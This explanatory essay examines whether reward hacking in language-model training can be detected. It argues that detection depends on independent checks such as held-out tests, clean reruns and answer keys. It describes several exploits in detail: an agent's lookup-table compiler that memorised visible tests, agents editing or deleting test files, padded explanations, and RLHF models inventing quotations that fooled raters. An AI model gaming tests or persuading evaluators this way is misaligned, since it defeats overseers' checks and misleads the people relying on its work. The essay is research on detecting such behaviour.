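# Independent ground truth and whether a reward exploit can be seen

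## What does it mean for a reward exploit to be legible?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by giving its attempts at a task a numerical score, called the reward, and using an algorithm to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, to make it better at following instructions, solving mathematics problems and writing code. A model can earn a high reward for bad work, such as a program that does not do its job or a false answer that reads well, and training may then produce more of the same. Researchers call this reward hacking. They often treat cheating on tests as easy to see and the persuasion of human raters as hard to see, but the reason for that difference, if it is real, is less obvious than it seems.

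### Where the reward comes from

In training, the model writes several answers to one prompt, the reward source (whatever issues the reward) scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights towards the answers that scored well. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rewarded answer gets a push of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If one of the two rewarded answers is wrong but passed the check, it gets the same +1.7 as the right one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, points out that the algorithm amplifies whatever the check accepts, including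 mistakes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the earlier method for training chat models, bases its reward on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and the reward model then scores the chat model's outputs during training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, puts a programmatic verifier in the reward model's place: a program that runs tests or compares an answer with a stored one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, uses the sum of all primes below 20 as an example. The verifier extracts the model's final answer, compares it with 77, and issues a reward of 1 if they match. For code, his example is a Fibonacci function that earns its reward by returning 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. (A function that stored those three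 numbers and computed nothing would earn it too.)

Lambert, who worked on the paper that coined the term RLVR, recalls that the method was originally going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fit poorly because many different programs can solve one coding task. It would also have blurred the distinction between the reward source and independent evidence, which matters for catching exploits. When a stored answer or test suite determines the reward, it is part of the reward source, so matching the answer or passing the tests is not separate evidence that the work is good.

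Many tasks, such as giving medical advice or writing fiction, have no answer key. For these, developers increasingly use an AI judge, a language model that scores outputs, and they often give it a rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria for a particular prompt, each covering one aspect of quality, such as factual correctness or tone. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents the approach as a middle ground between a simple right-or-wrong signal and an overall preference. The approach can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria leave out something that matters. A more accurate judge does not help with missing criteria.

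### Three scores for one output

Each of these sources produces a number, the training reward R, that stands in for something else. The intended reward, R*, is the score the same output would get if someone judged it by what the designer wants. The notation follows Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), who note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that establishing R* usually takes experts working without a time limit and therefore costs too much for training at scale.

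Establishing R* involves choosing what to reward as well as measuring it. Gupta and Joshi observe that a correct answer reached through nonsense reasoning deserves full marks if the designer wants correct final answers, but a verifier that accepts it has made an error if the designer wants valid reasoning. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an exploit occurred because they disagree about R*.

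An auditor cannot measure R* directly, so they estimate it with some procedure, such as further tests, a second look by a specialist, or an answer key. This procedure is the reference check, G. Papers often treat G as if it were R*. In *SpecBench*, for example, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, let them work against visible tests, and then scored the results on hidden tests, which they equate with R* in their formulas. They also concede that the hidden tests are finite and cannot certify a program in every use, so these tests are a G rather than R* itself.

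Some researchers avoid the gap between G and R* by building an artificial setting in which they know R*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans, trained a weaker reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score while they optimised against the weaker model. This gives an exact R*, but it is the R* of a model standing in for humans.

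The table below compares the three scores. The two compilers come from a single run in Zhao and colleagues' study, and the last row is a small example from Gupta and Joshi.

| Output | Training reward R | Reference check G | Intended reward R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real C compiler of 7,900 lines, with faults | 53% of visible tests | 43% of hidden tests | Middling |
| A "compiler" that looks up stored answers | 97% of visible tests | 0% of hidden tests | Very low |
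| "0.5" where the stored answer is "1/2" | 0, if the verifier compares text | A reader accepts it | Full |

The last row shows that reward sources can also be too strict and fail to reward good work. The dangerous error is being too lenient, as with the lookup compiler, because that rewards the model for bad work.

### Two exploits

A reward exploit is behaviour that training reinforces because it raises R without achieving what R* measures.

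The lookup compiler is an example in code. The task was to write a compiler for the C language. The agent, OpenAI's Codex, ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, indexed by a fingerprint of each program. When the "compiler" receives one of these programs, it finds the fingerprint and emits code that prints the recorded output, but it has nothing to look up for any other program. The search procedure that ran the agent already had a real compiler from an earlier step, but chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

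When the reward comes from human raters, the exploit consists of rhetoric. Wen and colleagues asked a model questions about long passages, with two possible answers to each, and gave evaluators three minutes to decide which answer was right. One question concerned the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The model chose the same wrong option before and after RLHF. Before RLHF it gave a loose argument for that option, and afterwards it gave apparent quotations full of figures about national research budgets, which Wen and colleagues identify as fabricated. The evaluator accepted the answer, explaining that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

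### Three things an observer may establish

Published definitions do not settle what "the model hacked its reward" means. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as any single action for which the training reward far exceeds the intended one. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define it as a systematic shift, over the course of optimisation, towards outputs that score high on R and do worse on R*. One wrong answer that happens to score high therefore counts as reward hacking under the first definition but not under the second. The definition used here is closer to the second, because an exploit is something training reinforces.

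It helps to separate three claims that an observer might try to prove.

Whether an output is wrong is a fact about that output alone. An observer can prove an error by checking the output against a reference, without knowing how the model was trained or what reward the output earned.

**The wrong output earned reward.** This is also a fact about one output, but showing it requires two measurements, a high reward R and a low ground-truth score G. The usual term in the literature is "false positive", and the false positive rate of a rater, judge or test is the share of wrong outputs it accepts.

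To see a reward exploit, an observer has to establish that the model has learned to produce outputs the reward source wrongly accepts. A single output can't prove this, because it is a fact about the training run. The observer has to compare the model before and after training, or follow it during training, and find that wrongly accepted outputs have become more common because they were rewarded.

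A model does not always learn to exploit a checker that accepts wrong outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a model on MBPP, a set of Python exercises whose tests were known to let wrong programs through. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out tests changed by only 0.20, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps. In another experiment in their survey, researchers planted an error in a checker so that the trigger "python" earned reward regardless of correctness. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. The model did not learn to use a planted trigger that worked only half the time. Whether training reinforced a trigger depended on how often the model could produce it and how much reward it gained by doing so.

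The two exploits above differ on this point. Wen and colleagues compared the same model before and after RLHF, so they could see what training had changed. Zhao and colleagues used a search procedure to select among programs written by agents that were already trained. The lookup compiler was wrong and still earned the top score. This shows that selecting on R can favour a fake over a real attempt, so it is reasonable to expect training to do the same, but the study did not observe a model acquiring the habit.

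An exploit is legible if someone other than the model can establish it from the evidence available. Strictly, that means establishing all three claims, though people often say they have "seen" a reward hack when they have established only that a wrong output scored well. Legibility also depends on which evidence the observer has. Someone with only the visible test report sees a score of 97% and an apparently good compiler, while someone with the hidden tests sees the same program score 0%.

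### Independent ground truth

Independent ground truth is evidence of whether an output succeeded. It must come from somewhere other than the reward source, it must not share that source's errors, and the model must not be able to influence it.

Each condition rules out a tempting check. Rerunning the visible tests produces a new report, but it still comes from the reward source. A developer who reads a few outputs is separate from the reward source but may be fooled by the same things that fooled the raters. Wen and colleagues warn that developers' spot-checks can fail for this reason, and they count themselves among those who could be fooled. A test script in a folder that the agent can edit is open to the model's influence, however well it is written. It is harder to tell whether a real check meets the conditions than to state them.

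The common forms are these:

- **Held-out tests**, which are tests of the same task that the model never sees and earns nothing for passing. Zhao and colleagues wrote theirs to combine features that the visible tests exercise one at a time, so that they added no new requirement. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that gives coding agents easy chances to cheat, set aside a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and did not tell the agents.
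- **A rerun in a clean environment**, where the auditor takes the submitted work away from the machine the model had access to and runs it against untouched copies of the tests. This undoes tampering, and sometimes it clears the output. In one of Gabor and colleagues' runs Google's Gemini altered the test script, but its solution was correct by the original script as well.
- **Untimed expert review.** The answer key behind Wen and colleagues' reading questions came from three to five people per question with no time limit, against the three minutes their evaluators had. Answers that such a process treats as correct are gold labels.
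- **Later outcomes**, such as whether a forecast comes true or whether a program breaks once people depend on it.

All of these are still estimates of R*. They can miss an exploit, and they can also fail a genuine attempt that mishandles one unusual case, so a low G alone does not prove that the model exploited anything.

### The question

One explanation of why some exploits are easier to see than others points to the reward source. Wen and colleagues give it its clearest basis. They argue that earlier work mostly studied models exploiting a training reward that people could see through, such as a summariser that produced barely readable text because an automatic word-overlap score liked it. A model that has learned to exploit human judgement itself is another matter, because the people who would catch it are the people it misleads. On this account programs leave visible exploits and raters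 leave invisible ones. Some authors go further and doubt that programs leave any: Gupta and Joshi cite a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the ground that a model cannot trick a compiler. (The lookup table did not need to trick a compiler. The tests were the weak point.)

One of the earlier cases that Wen and colleagues list does not fit the simple version well. A model learned to write long, poorer answers from a reward model trained on human upvotes. Although the reward came from human approval, people noticed the exploit, and Wen and colleagues include it among those that did not mislead people.

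The other explanation is that the visibility of an exploit depends much less on the reward source than on whether anyone holds independent ground truth. The lookup compiler was visible because hidden tests existed. The invented quotations were visible to the researchers, if not to the evaluator, because an answer key existed. Wang and colleagues make a similar claim about why exploits arise, attributing the core instability to the imperfection of every reward and "not the specific reward source". But exploits from different sources could share that cause without being equally easy to see.

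The two explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary practice because the reward source and the available ground truth usually change together. Developers use a programmatic verifier where answers are checkable, and raters or AI judges where they are not. The informative cases are those where raters issue the reward but somebody else knows the right answers, or where a program issues the reward and nobody has a second check. If legibility depends on the reward source, an answer key should do little to expose persuasion, and exploits of tests should stay visible without a second check. If it depends on ground truth, an answer key should expose persuasion, and exploits of tests should be hard to see without a second check.

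## How does an independent check expose the exploit of a programmatic verifier?

When a program issues the reward, an auditor can usually score the same work twice, first with the tests the model worked against and then with tests it never saw and could not change. If the model earned its score by exploiting the visible tests, the second score should be much lower. This is the simplest setting in which independent ground truth can expose an exploit, and researchers have measured it in some detail.

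### From the visible tests to the held-out ones

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. It receives a task description and a set of visible tests, then edits its code and reruns the tests until they pass. The share of tests it passes is its training reward, or the score it works towards if nobody is training it.

After the agent finishes, the auditor restores the original test files in case the agent changed them. The auditor then copies the submitted code into a clean environment, such as a new container with none of the agent's other files, and runs the tests again. Finally, the auditor runs the held-out tests.

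The scores below are invented to show which step exposes each exploit. Every agent reports a perfect score, but in the second and third rows the code passes only 60% of the tests.

| What the agent did | Reported score | Original tests restored | Clean environment | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted the tests it failed | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
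| Added a file that changes the reported results | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Stored the answers to the visible tests | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Built features that work only one at a time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Copied a published solution | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Altered tests are the easiest to detect, because the auditor can compare the files with the originals and see any edit, even one that made no difference to the score. Researchers disagree on whether to count such harmless edits as reward hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to the test files, even when the final answer was correct. Gabor and colleagues make an exception for deletion. Google's Gemini deleted the test script in six of their runs, but its solution was correct each time, and they attribute the deletions to a trained habit of tidying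 up.

Restoring the test files does not protect the result if other files can affect it. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, restores the test files it lists but leaves in place other files that the agent added. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes how one such file can overwrite the reported outcome of each test, which would let an agent pass almost every task.

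A clean environment removes this problem because the extra files aren't copied into it. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told models to earn full marks on 102 command-line tasks without doing the work. They graded the results either in the original environment or in a fresh one that received only the expected outputs. With publicly documented exploits as a guide, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 88.2% of attempts when graded in the original environments and 3.9% when graded in the fresh ones. Honest attempts passed about equally often in both.

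The benefit disappeared when the model could read the verifier's code. The model then succeeded in 82.4% of attempts in the original environments and 89.9% in the fresh ones. A fresh environment stops the agent from interfering with the tests but doesn't make the tests stronger, so an agent that knows what they check can still produce work that passes them and does nothing else. Zeng and colleagues also had a weaker model repeatedly attack and repair the verifiers, which lowered the success rate to 49.3%.

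Setting up a clean environment also takes care. In one of their tasks, the new environment received the agent's whole application folder, so the agent's own tests could still replace the genuine ones. The grader in *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, guards against other things an agent can leave behind. It stops any processes still running, ignores instruction files in the workspace, and records the agent's changes without relying on settings the agent could have edited.

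Neither of these steps catches stored answers. The lookup compiler described earlier did not change the visible tests, so it would still pass them on a clean machine. Only new inputs expose it and partial implementations that handle little beyond what the visible tests cover.

The last row of the table is a case that no test of the code can expose. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes agents that were supposed to repair a bug but instead found and used the published fix. The code is correct, so it will pass further tests too. If the designer only wants a working repair, R* is high and nothing has gone wrong. If training is meant to teach the model to work out repairs, the reward has reinforced the wrong skill, and the evidence is in the record of the agent's actions rather than in the code. The developers responded by cutting off network access to the fixes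 and clearing stored copies from the environment.

### Measuring the gap

Zhao and colleagues turned the comparison with held-out tests into a number. For a program c, the gap is

Δ(c) = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed).

The held-out score is subtracted from the visible score because a low held-out score alone can mean just that the agent is a poor programmer. The genuine compiler described earlier has a gap of 10 percentage points (53 − 43), and the lookup table that replaced it has a gap of 97. The gap measures how far the visible score overstates the program's performance, so a small gap does not show that the program is good. Some other attempts at the compiler had a gap of zero because they did not work at all.

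Claude's C Compiler is a good example. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision. It passes 45 of the 46 visible tests for the compiler task (97.8%) and 249 of the 299 held-out tests (83.3%), a gap of 14.5 points.

Almost all of that gap comes from programs that a compiler should reject. The held-out suite has 61 tests with invalid code, such as a call that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters, and Claude's compiler often accepts it. Its developers had tested it on a standard collection of more than 900 C programs, and it handles all of them correctly, but that collection doesn't test whether a compiler rejects invalid code.

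Zhao and colleagues call this a reward hacking gap, which seems too strong because nobody optimised the compiler against their visible tests. The held-out tests revealed a blind spot in the collection that the developers did use. The example also does not quite fit the idea that the held-out tests only combine features that the visible tests cover one at a time, because rejecting invalid programs is a separate requirement of the C language that the visible tests leave out.

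### What SpecBench found

The tasks in SpecBench range from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. The agents came close to full marks on the visible tests almost regardless of model, so those scores were nearly useless for telling good programs from bad ones. The held-out scores varied widely.

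Gaps could be larger on larger tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (28 in their abstract). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small tasks produced awkward failures, while some large ones split neatly into independent parts.

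Zhao and colleagues ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that weaker models matched stronger ones on the visible tests but scored well below them on the held-out tests. Someone who switched to a cheaper, weaker model and watched only the visible tests would therefore see little change.

The lookup table is the most striking exploit in the study but not a typical one. A more common failure came up in the task of building a database. One program passed every visible test and only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each piece worked alone. When a query joined employees to departments and then grouped the result by a column from the joined table, the grouping code could not find the column. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate, and they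 found deliberate exploits to be rare. (Whether such a gap should count as an exploit at all is a separate problem.)

Giving the agent harder visible tests does not reliably narrow the gap. When the visible suite included tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. Tests that the agent can see also become part of the reward source, so the auditor still needs tests that the agent can't see.

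More optimisation didn't reliably close the gap either. An earlier version of the same study instead checked whether improvements held up in real use. Agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the program's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of a full training job that used it. In 73.8% of the optimisations, the program ran faster on its own but the full job did not. The difference between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps to 57.8 after 100.

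That is some evidence that optimisation pressure itself widens the gap, although the hidden measure can't distinguish a trick from a real speed-up that was too small to matter. As in SpecBench, the agents used fixed models to search for better programs. To see training produce an exploit, a researcher needs to score a model's outputs as it learns.

### Scoring every output with two verifiers

One way to expose an exploit is to build a second check into each training problem. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes djinn, a collection of about 750 coding problems for studying exploits. Each problem has a verifier with one of 26 types of deliberate flaw, and djinn also has a secure verifier without those flaws. With the simplest flaw, the verifier accepts any program that contains a particular comment. EleutherAI's *Djinn*, the project's documentation,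 requires a reference solution to pass both verifiers and a sample exploit to pass only the flawed one.

The score for each output is the flawed verifier's reward minus the secure verifier's. A correct program gets 1 − 1 = 0, a wrong program that fails both gets 0 − 0 = 0, and a successful exploit gets 1 − 0 = 1. The auditor can therefore identify each program that earned undeserved reward and count these programs throughout training.

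A score of 1 does not always mean that the model used the planted flaw. If the flawed verifier runs too few tests, it will also pass honest attempts that contain bugs, and EleutherAI found that many of the apparent hacks in one training run were such attempts.

The group had trouble getting models to learn the exploits. When it trained Qwen 3 models by reinforcement learning, the difference between the two rewards grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward, unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits. A researcher with only the flawed verifier would have seen the reward rise but could not have known how much of the increase was genuine.

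In a later study with 1,200 problems, EleutherAI instead fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits and had both verifiers judge every solution. The exploit rate rose from about 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last. Many of the earliest exploits looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, for 62.5% of the 56 exploits, the model's written reasoning did not mention cheating or bypassing anything. By a later checkpoint, that figure had fallen to 16.7%. The paired verifiers could detect these exploits because they compare results and do not depend on the model's intentions. But the model was imitating examples, so the study does not show how reward would have changed its behaviour.

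*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) detects cheating directly instead of comparing outcomes. Its designers plant opportunities to cheat in command-line tasks, and the environment flags any run that takes one. An earlier environment of this type contained a hidden solution file and flagged any run that read it. This method avoids confusing exploits with bugs, but it can only detect exploits that the designers thought of.

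Where no secure verifier exists, researchers sometimes use a stronger model to approximate one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model trained on rewards from a small AI verifier, and GPT-4o scored its answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The verifier's scores and GPT-4o's stayed close for about 450 training iterations and then diverged sharply. The divergence dates the start of the exploit quite well, though GPT-4o also makes scoring errors.

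### An experiment with an exact answer

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided that weakness by choosing a task in which they could compute the true reward of every output. The model has to explain the decisions of an authorisation policy, which is a short list of rules for allowing or blocking an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the destination of the data and the number of past violations, and each feature has a few possible values. That makes 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a computer to work out the policy's decision on each.

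With all of the decisions in a table, a program that the paper calls an oracle can find the real reasons for any of them. It holds a set of features fixed and varies the others. If the decision never changes, the set is sufficient to explain it. The oracle searches the 1,024 possible sets for the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if they lose any feature.

To score an explanation, another program lists the features it cites. Precision, P, is the share of these features that belong to at least one minimal set. Recall, Q, is the largest share of any one minimal set that the explanation covers. The true reward is 2PQ/(P + Q), minus penalties for running too long or stating the wrong decision.

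They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for 150 steps on a flawed reward that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient. Adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the reward did not penalize the model for citing irrelevant ones.

The model learned to do that. On 96 cases from policies outside the training set, the flawed reward ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two control runs started from the same model but used the exact reward, and their scores rose to 0.838 and 0.905, so the fall was not a failure of the training method.

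One late explanation shows how the exploit worked. It cited eight features to explain why the policy had blocked an intern's email, but only three of them mattered. The flawed reward gave it 1.00. Its precision was 3/8, or 0.375, so even with perfect recall its true reward comes to 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375, or about 0.55, which matches the score that Arunkumar and colleagues recorded.

The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, while it fell in the controls. The explanations did not get longer, so a monitor for longer answers would have missed the padding.

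This experiment meets every requirement for a legible exploit. The explanations cited false reasons but still earned high reward, and false reasons became more common during training on that reward but not during training on the exact reward.

Another of their runs shows why a gap between the two scores would not have been enough to establish an exploit. The reward in this run depended only on whether the explanation stated the right decision. Nearly every answer did, so the reward rose to 1.000 almost at once. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the answers in a group had the same score, which left the model nothing to learn from. The true score ended at 0.714. The reward greatly overstated the quality of the explanations, but the model had hardly learned anything, so the gap did not come from a learned exploit.

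Arunkumar and colleagues also tried an AI judge, which did no measurable harm. The true score ended at 0.865, against an average of 0.871 for the controls. After these runs, they measured how often each reward would prefer the worse of two explanations, and found 9% for the judge and 21% for the flawed sufficiency reward. But they did only one run with the judge, and it only listed the features each explanation cited, while the exact oracle still decided which features mattered. The result is weak evidence about judges that have to assess quality themselves.

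The other results are also limited, because the training runs used models of about 4 billion parameters and a single narrow type of task. The size of the damage also failed to replicate. Relative to the controls, the damage from the sufficiency reward was 0.218 in the original runs, but between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs with different software and settings. All ten showed some damage, and in seven it was more than twice the standard error. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference in size, but none accounted for it.

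An auditor who looks only at the average score can miss an exploit even when the check is exact. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on five real policies, the model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest overall score, 0.779, against 0.728 for the original model, though the difference was within the margin of error. Explanations that cite nearly everything happened to score well on these policies, and the padding was visible only in recall, which had risen from 0.800 to 0.965.

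## Does persuasion of raters become visible when the right answers are known?

When people supply the reward, an auditor who has the right answers can compare the raters' verdicts with them. If training has taught a model to persuade raters, their false positive rate should rise. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) were the first to measure this directly with real people. They found a large increase, although a later critique casts doubt on its cause.

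### Reading questions

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks for which they could compute R*. One task uses reading questions from QuALITY, a dataset of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each question had four options, and they kept the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. R* was 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the argument.

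The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, separately against two reward models. One had learned to predict how people judge answers and arguments for this kind of question. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' replies.

Thirty-five evaluators then judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students, and they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide. They did not know which version of the model had written an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice. Each evaluator stated how confident they were that the answer was right, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

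The table gives the results for these questions and for the programming problems described below.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

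Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports a change of −1.8 points for the model trained with the general reward model. A developer who had only the approval figures would have concluded that this model had improved by 9.4 points, but the answer key shows that it had not improved.

The false positive rates are the most informative figures because Wen and colleagues computed them only on questions that both versions got wrong. Each reading question has two options, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong answer and differed only in how they argued for it. The increase of about 24 points therefore measures how much more persuasive the arguments became. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted these wrong answers more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

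Carelessness does not explain the increase, because the evaluators used their full three minutes for both versions and 71% to 76% of them made more errors after training. They also became surer of their mistakes, reporting 100% confidence in more of them.

The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Some of the earlier arguments also switched from one option to the other partway through. After training, the arguments supported the same option throughout, and some quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support it. Checking that these quotations appear in the passage is therefore not enough to expose the error.

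To show that the flawed reward caused the change, Wen and colleagues also trained the model on R* itself and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the flawed reward. The model's arguments on the reading questions became unconvincing, since it had not been rewarded for arguing well, and many evaluators chose "unsure". This comparison suggests that the persuasion came from the flawed reward and not from reinforcement learning itself. It serves the same purpose as the control runs on an exact reward in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment.

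The answer key covers only the model's choice, not its argument, so it doesn't reveal invented quotations that support a correct choice.

### Programs that pass simple tests

The programming half of the study is less well known but more informative about whether the reward source matters. Its problems come from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming tasks. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute.

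In a pilot study, raters judged programs mostly by writing and running small tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The stand-in copies this habit by giving a reward of 1 if a program passes the two simplest tests that APPS supplies for the problem. The simplest tests are the ones that programs from the original model passed most often. R* is 1 only if the program passes all of the supplied tests, about 34 on average.

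Two simple tests, used as a stand-in for the raters, predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater did, and better than R*, the ground truth. The stand-in's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between R* and human verdicts.

After training DeepSeek-Coder-7B on this reward, Wen and colleagues gave ten students with Python experience ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct and confident verdict. Their false positive rate was 18.3 points higher for the trained model's programs, as the table shows. They spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, but still made more mistakes.

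In one example, both models wrote incorrect programs, but the original model's passed 58.1% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed only 32.6%. The original model's program had a clear structure, and the evaluator spotted a missing condition by reading it. The trained model's program was too tangled to follow, so the evaluator wrote three tests. The program passed all three, and the evaluator accepted it.

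The evaluators' tests were not part of the model's training. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict what people would test. A simpler explanation is that a program that handles simple inputs will pass simple tests, whoever writes them. The evaluators' tests missed much the same errors as the reward did, so the extra tests did not help them much.

The training reward in this experiment came from a program, and the model exploited it much as the coding agents in SpecBench exploited their visible tests. The same behaviour also misled human evaluators. The full set of APPS tests showed both that the model's programs did not deserve their reward and that the evaluators were wrong to accept them. An auditor would find this exploit the same way whether it is classed as an exploit of a verifier or of human judgement.

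However, the training reward in this experiment did not use human judgments. The experiment shows that an exploit that works on a program can also work on people, but it is only indirect evidence about what a model would learn from human approval of its code.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on the study, but ended up publishing a critique of it on the ICLR 2026 blog track, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and at first got the same result, with reward rising during training while accuracy fell somewhat. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. Even the published starting model chose B 88.5% of the time. This seemed odd, so they checked the code and found two problems.

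Neither reward model was given the story. Each received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could assess whether the argument sounded right but not whether it was true.

The model in training did receive the story, but the code cut it off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that 86–88% did not. This is an AI judge's estimate, though GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the whole story. For most questions, then, the model could only guess, and a reward model that was not given the story could not penalise it for inventing support for its guess.

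Chandna and colleagues then corrected the experiment. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, and switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 cannot process such long texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. The reward rose along with accuracy, so they saw no sign of an exploit.

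This reversal does not show that the missing story caused the original exploit. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but withheld the story, as in the original. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the story explains most of the gain in accuracy. But the pattern they call reward hacking, in which the reward rises and accuracy falls, did not return, so changing either the model or the instructions was enough to remove it. This result does not support their summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information.

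The exploit may also have persisted in that further run. Accuracy fell by less than two points in the original experiment, so a fall in accuracy is weak evidence for telling the two runs apart. If a model's reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance, it may well be learning to sound convincing. Only a study of people judging its answers could settle this, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one. They also reran only one of the three experiments, because each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, because it was not given the story either, but they did not test this.

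The programming experiment has milder versions of these faults. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and the model could write no more than 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have pushed the model towards dense code that is harder for people to read. That could account for part of the increase in false positives, but they did not retrain the model without the limit, so the size of the effect is unknown.

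Wen and colleagues responded that they had left the information out by design, because people who evaluate models also work with limited information. Their first author pointed out that the human judges in an earlier study of debate had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine, and that Wen and colleagues' paper did not mention either restriction. An appendix to that paper does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

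This dispute is partly about what counts as standard practice. Wen and colleagues presented their result as emerging from ordinary training, in contrast to earlier studies that set out to produce misleading models. They did not ask the model to mislead anyone or deliberately reward it for doing so. But the critics have a strong case against calling the reading experiment ordinary RLHF, because a developer who wanted correct answers about a story would normally let the reward model read it. The critics do not dispute that training on human feedback in general gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their users.

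### Two uses for the right answers

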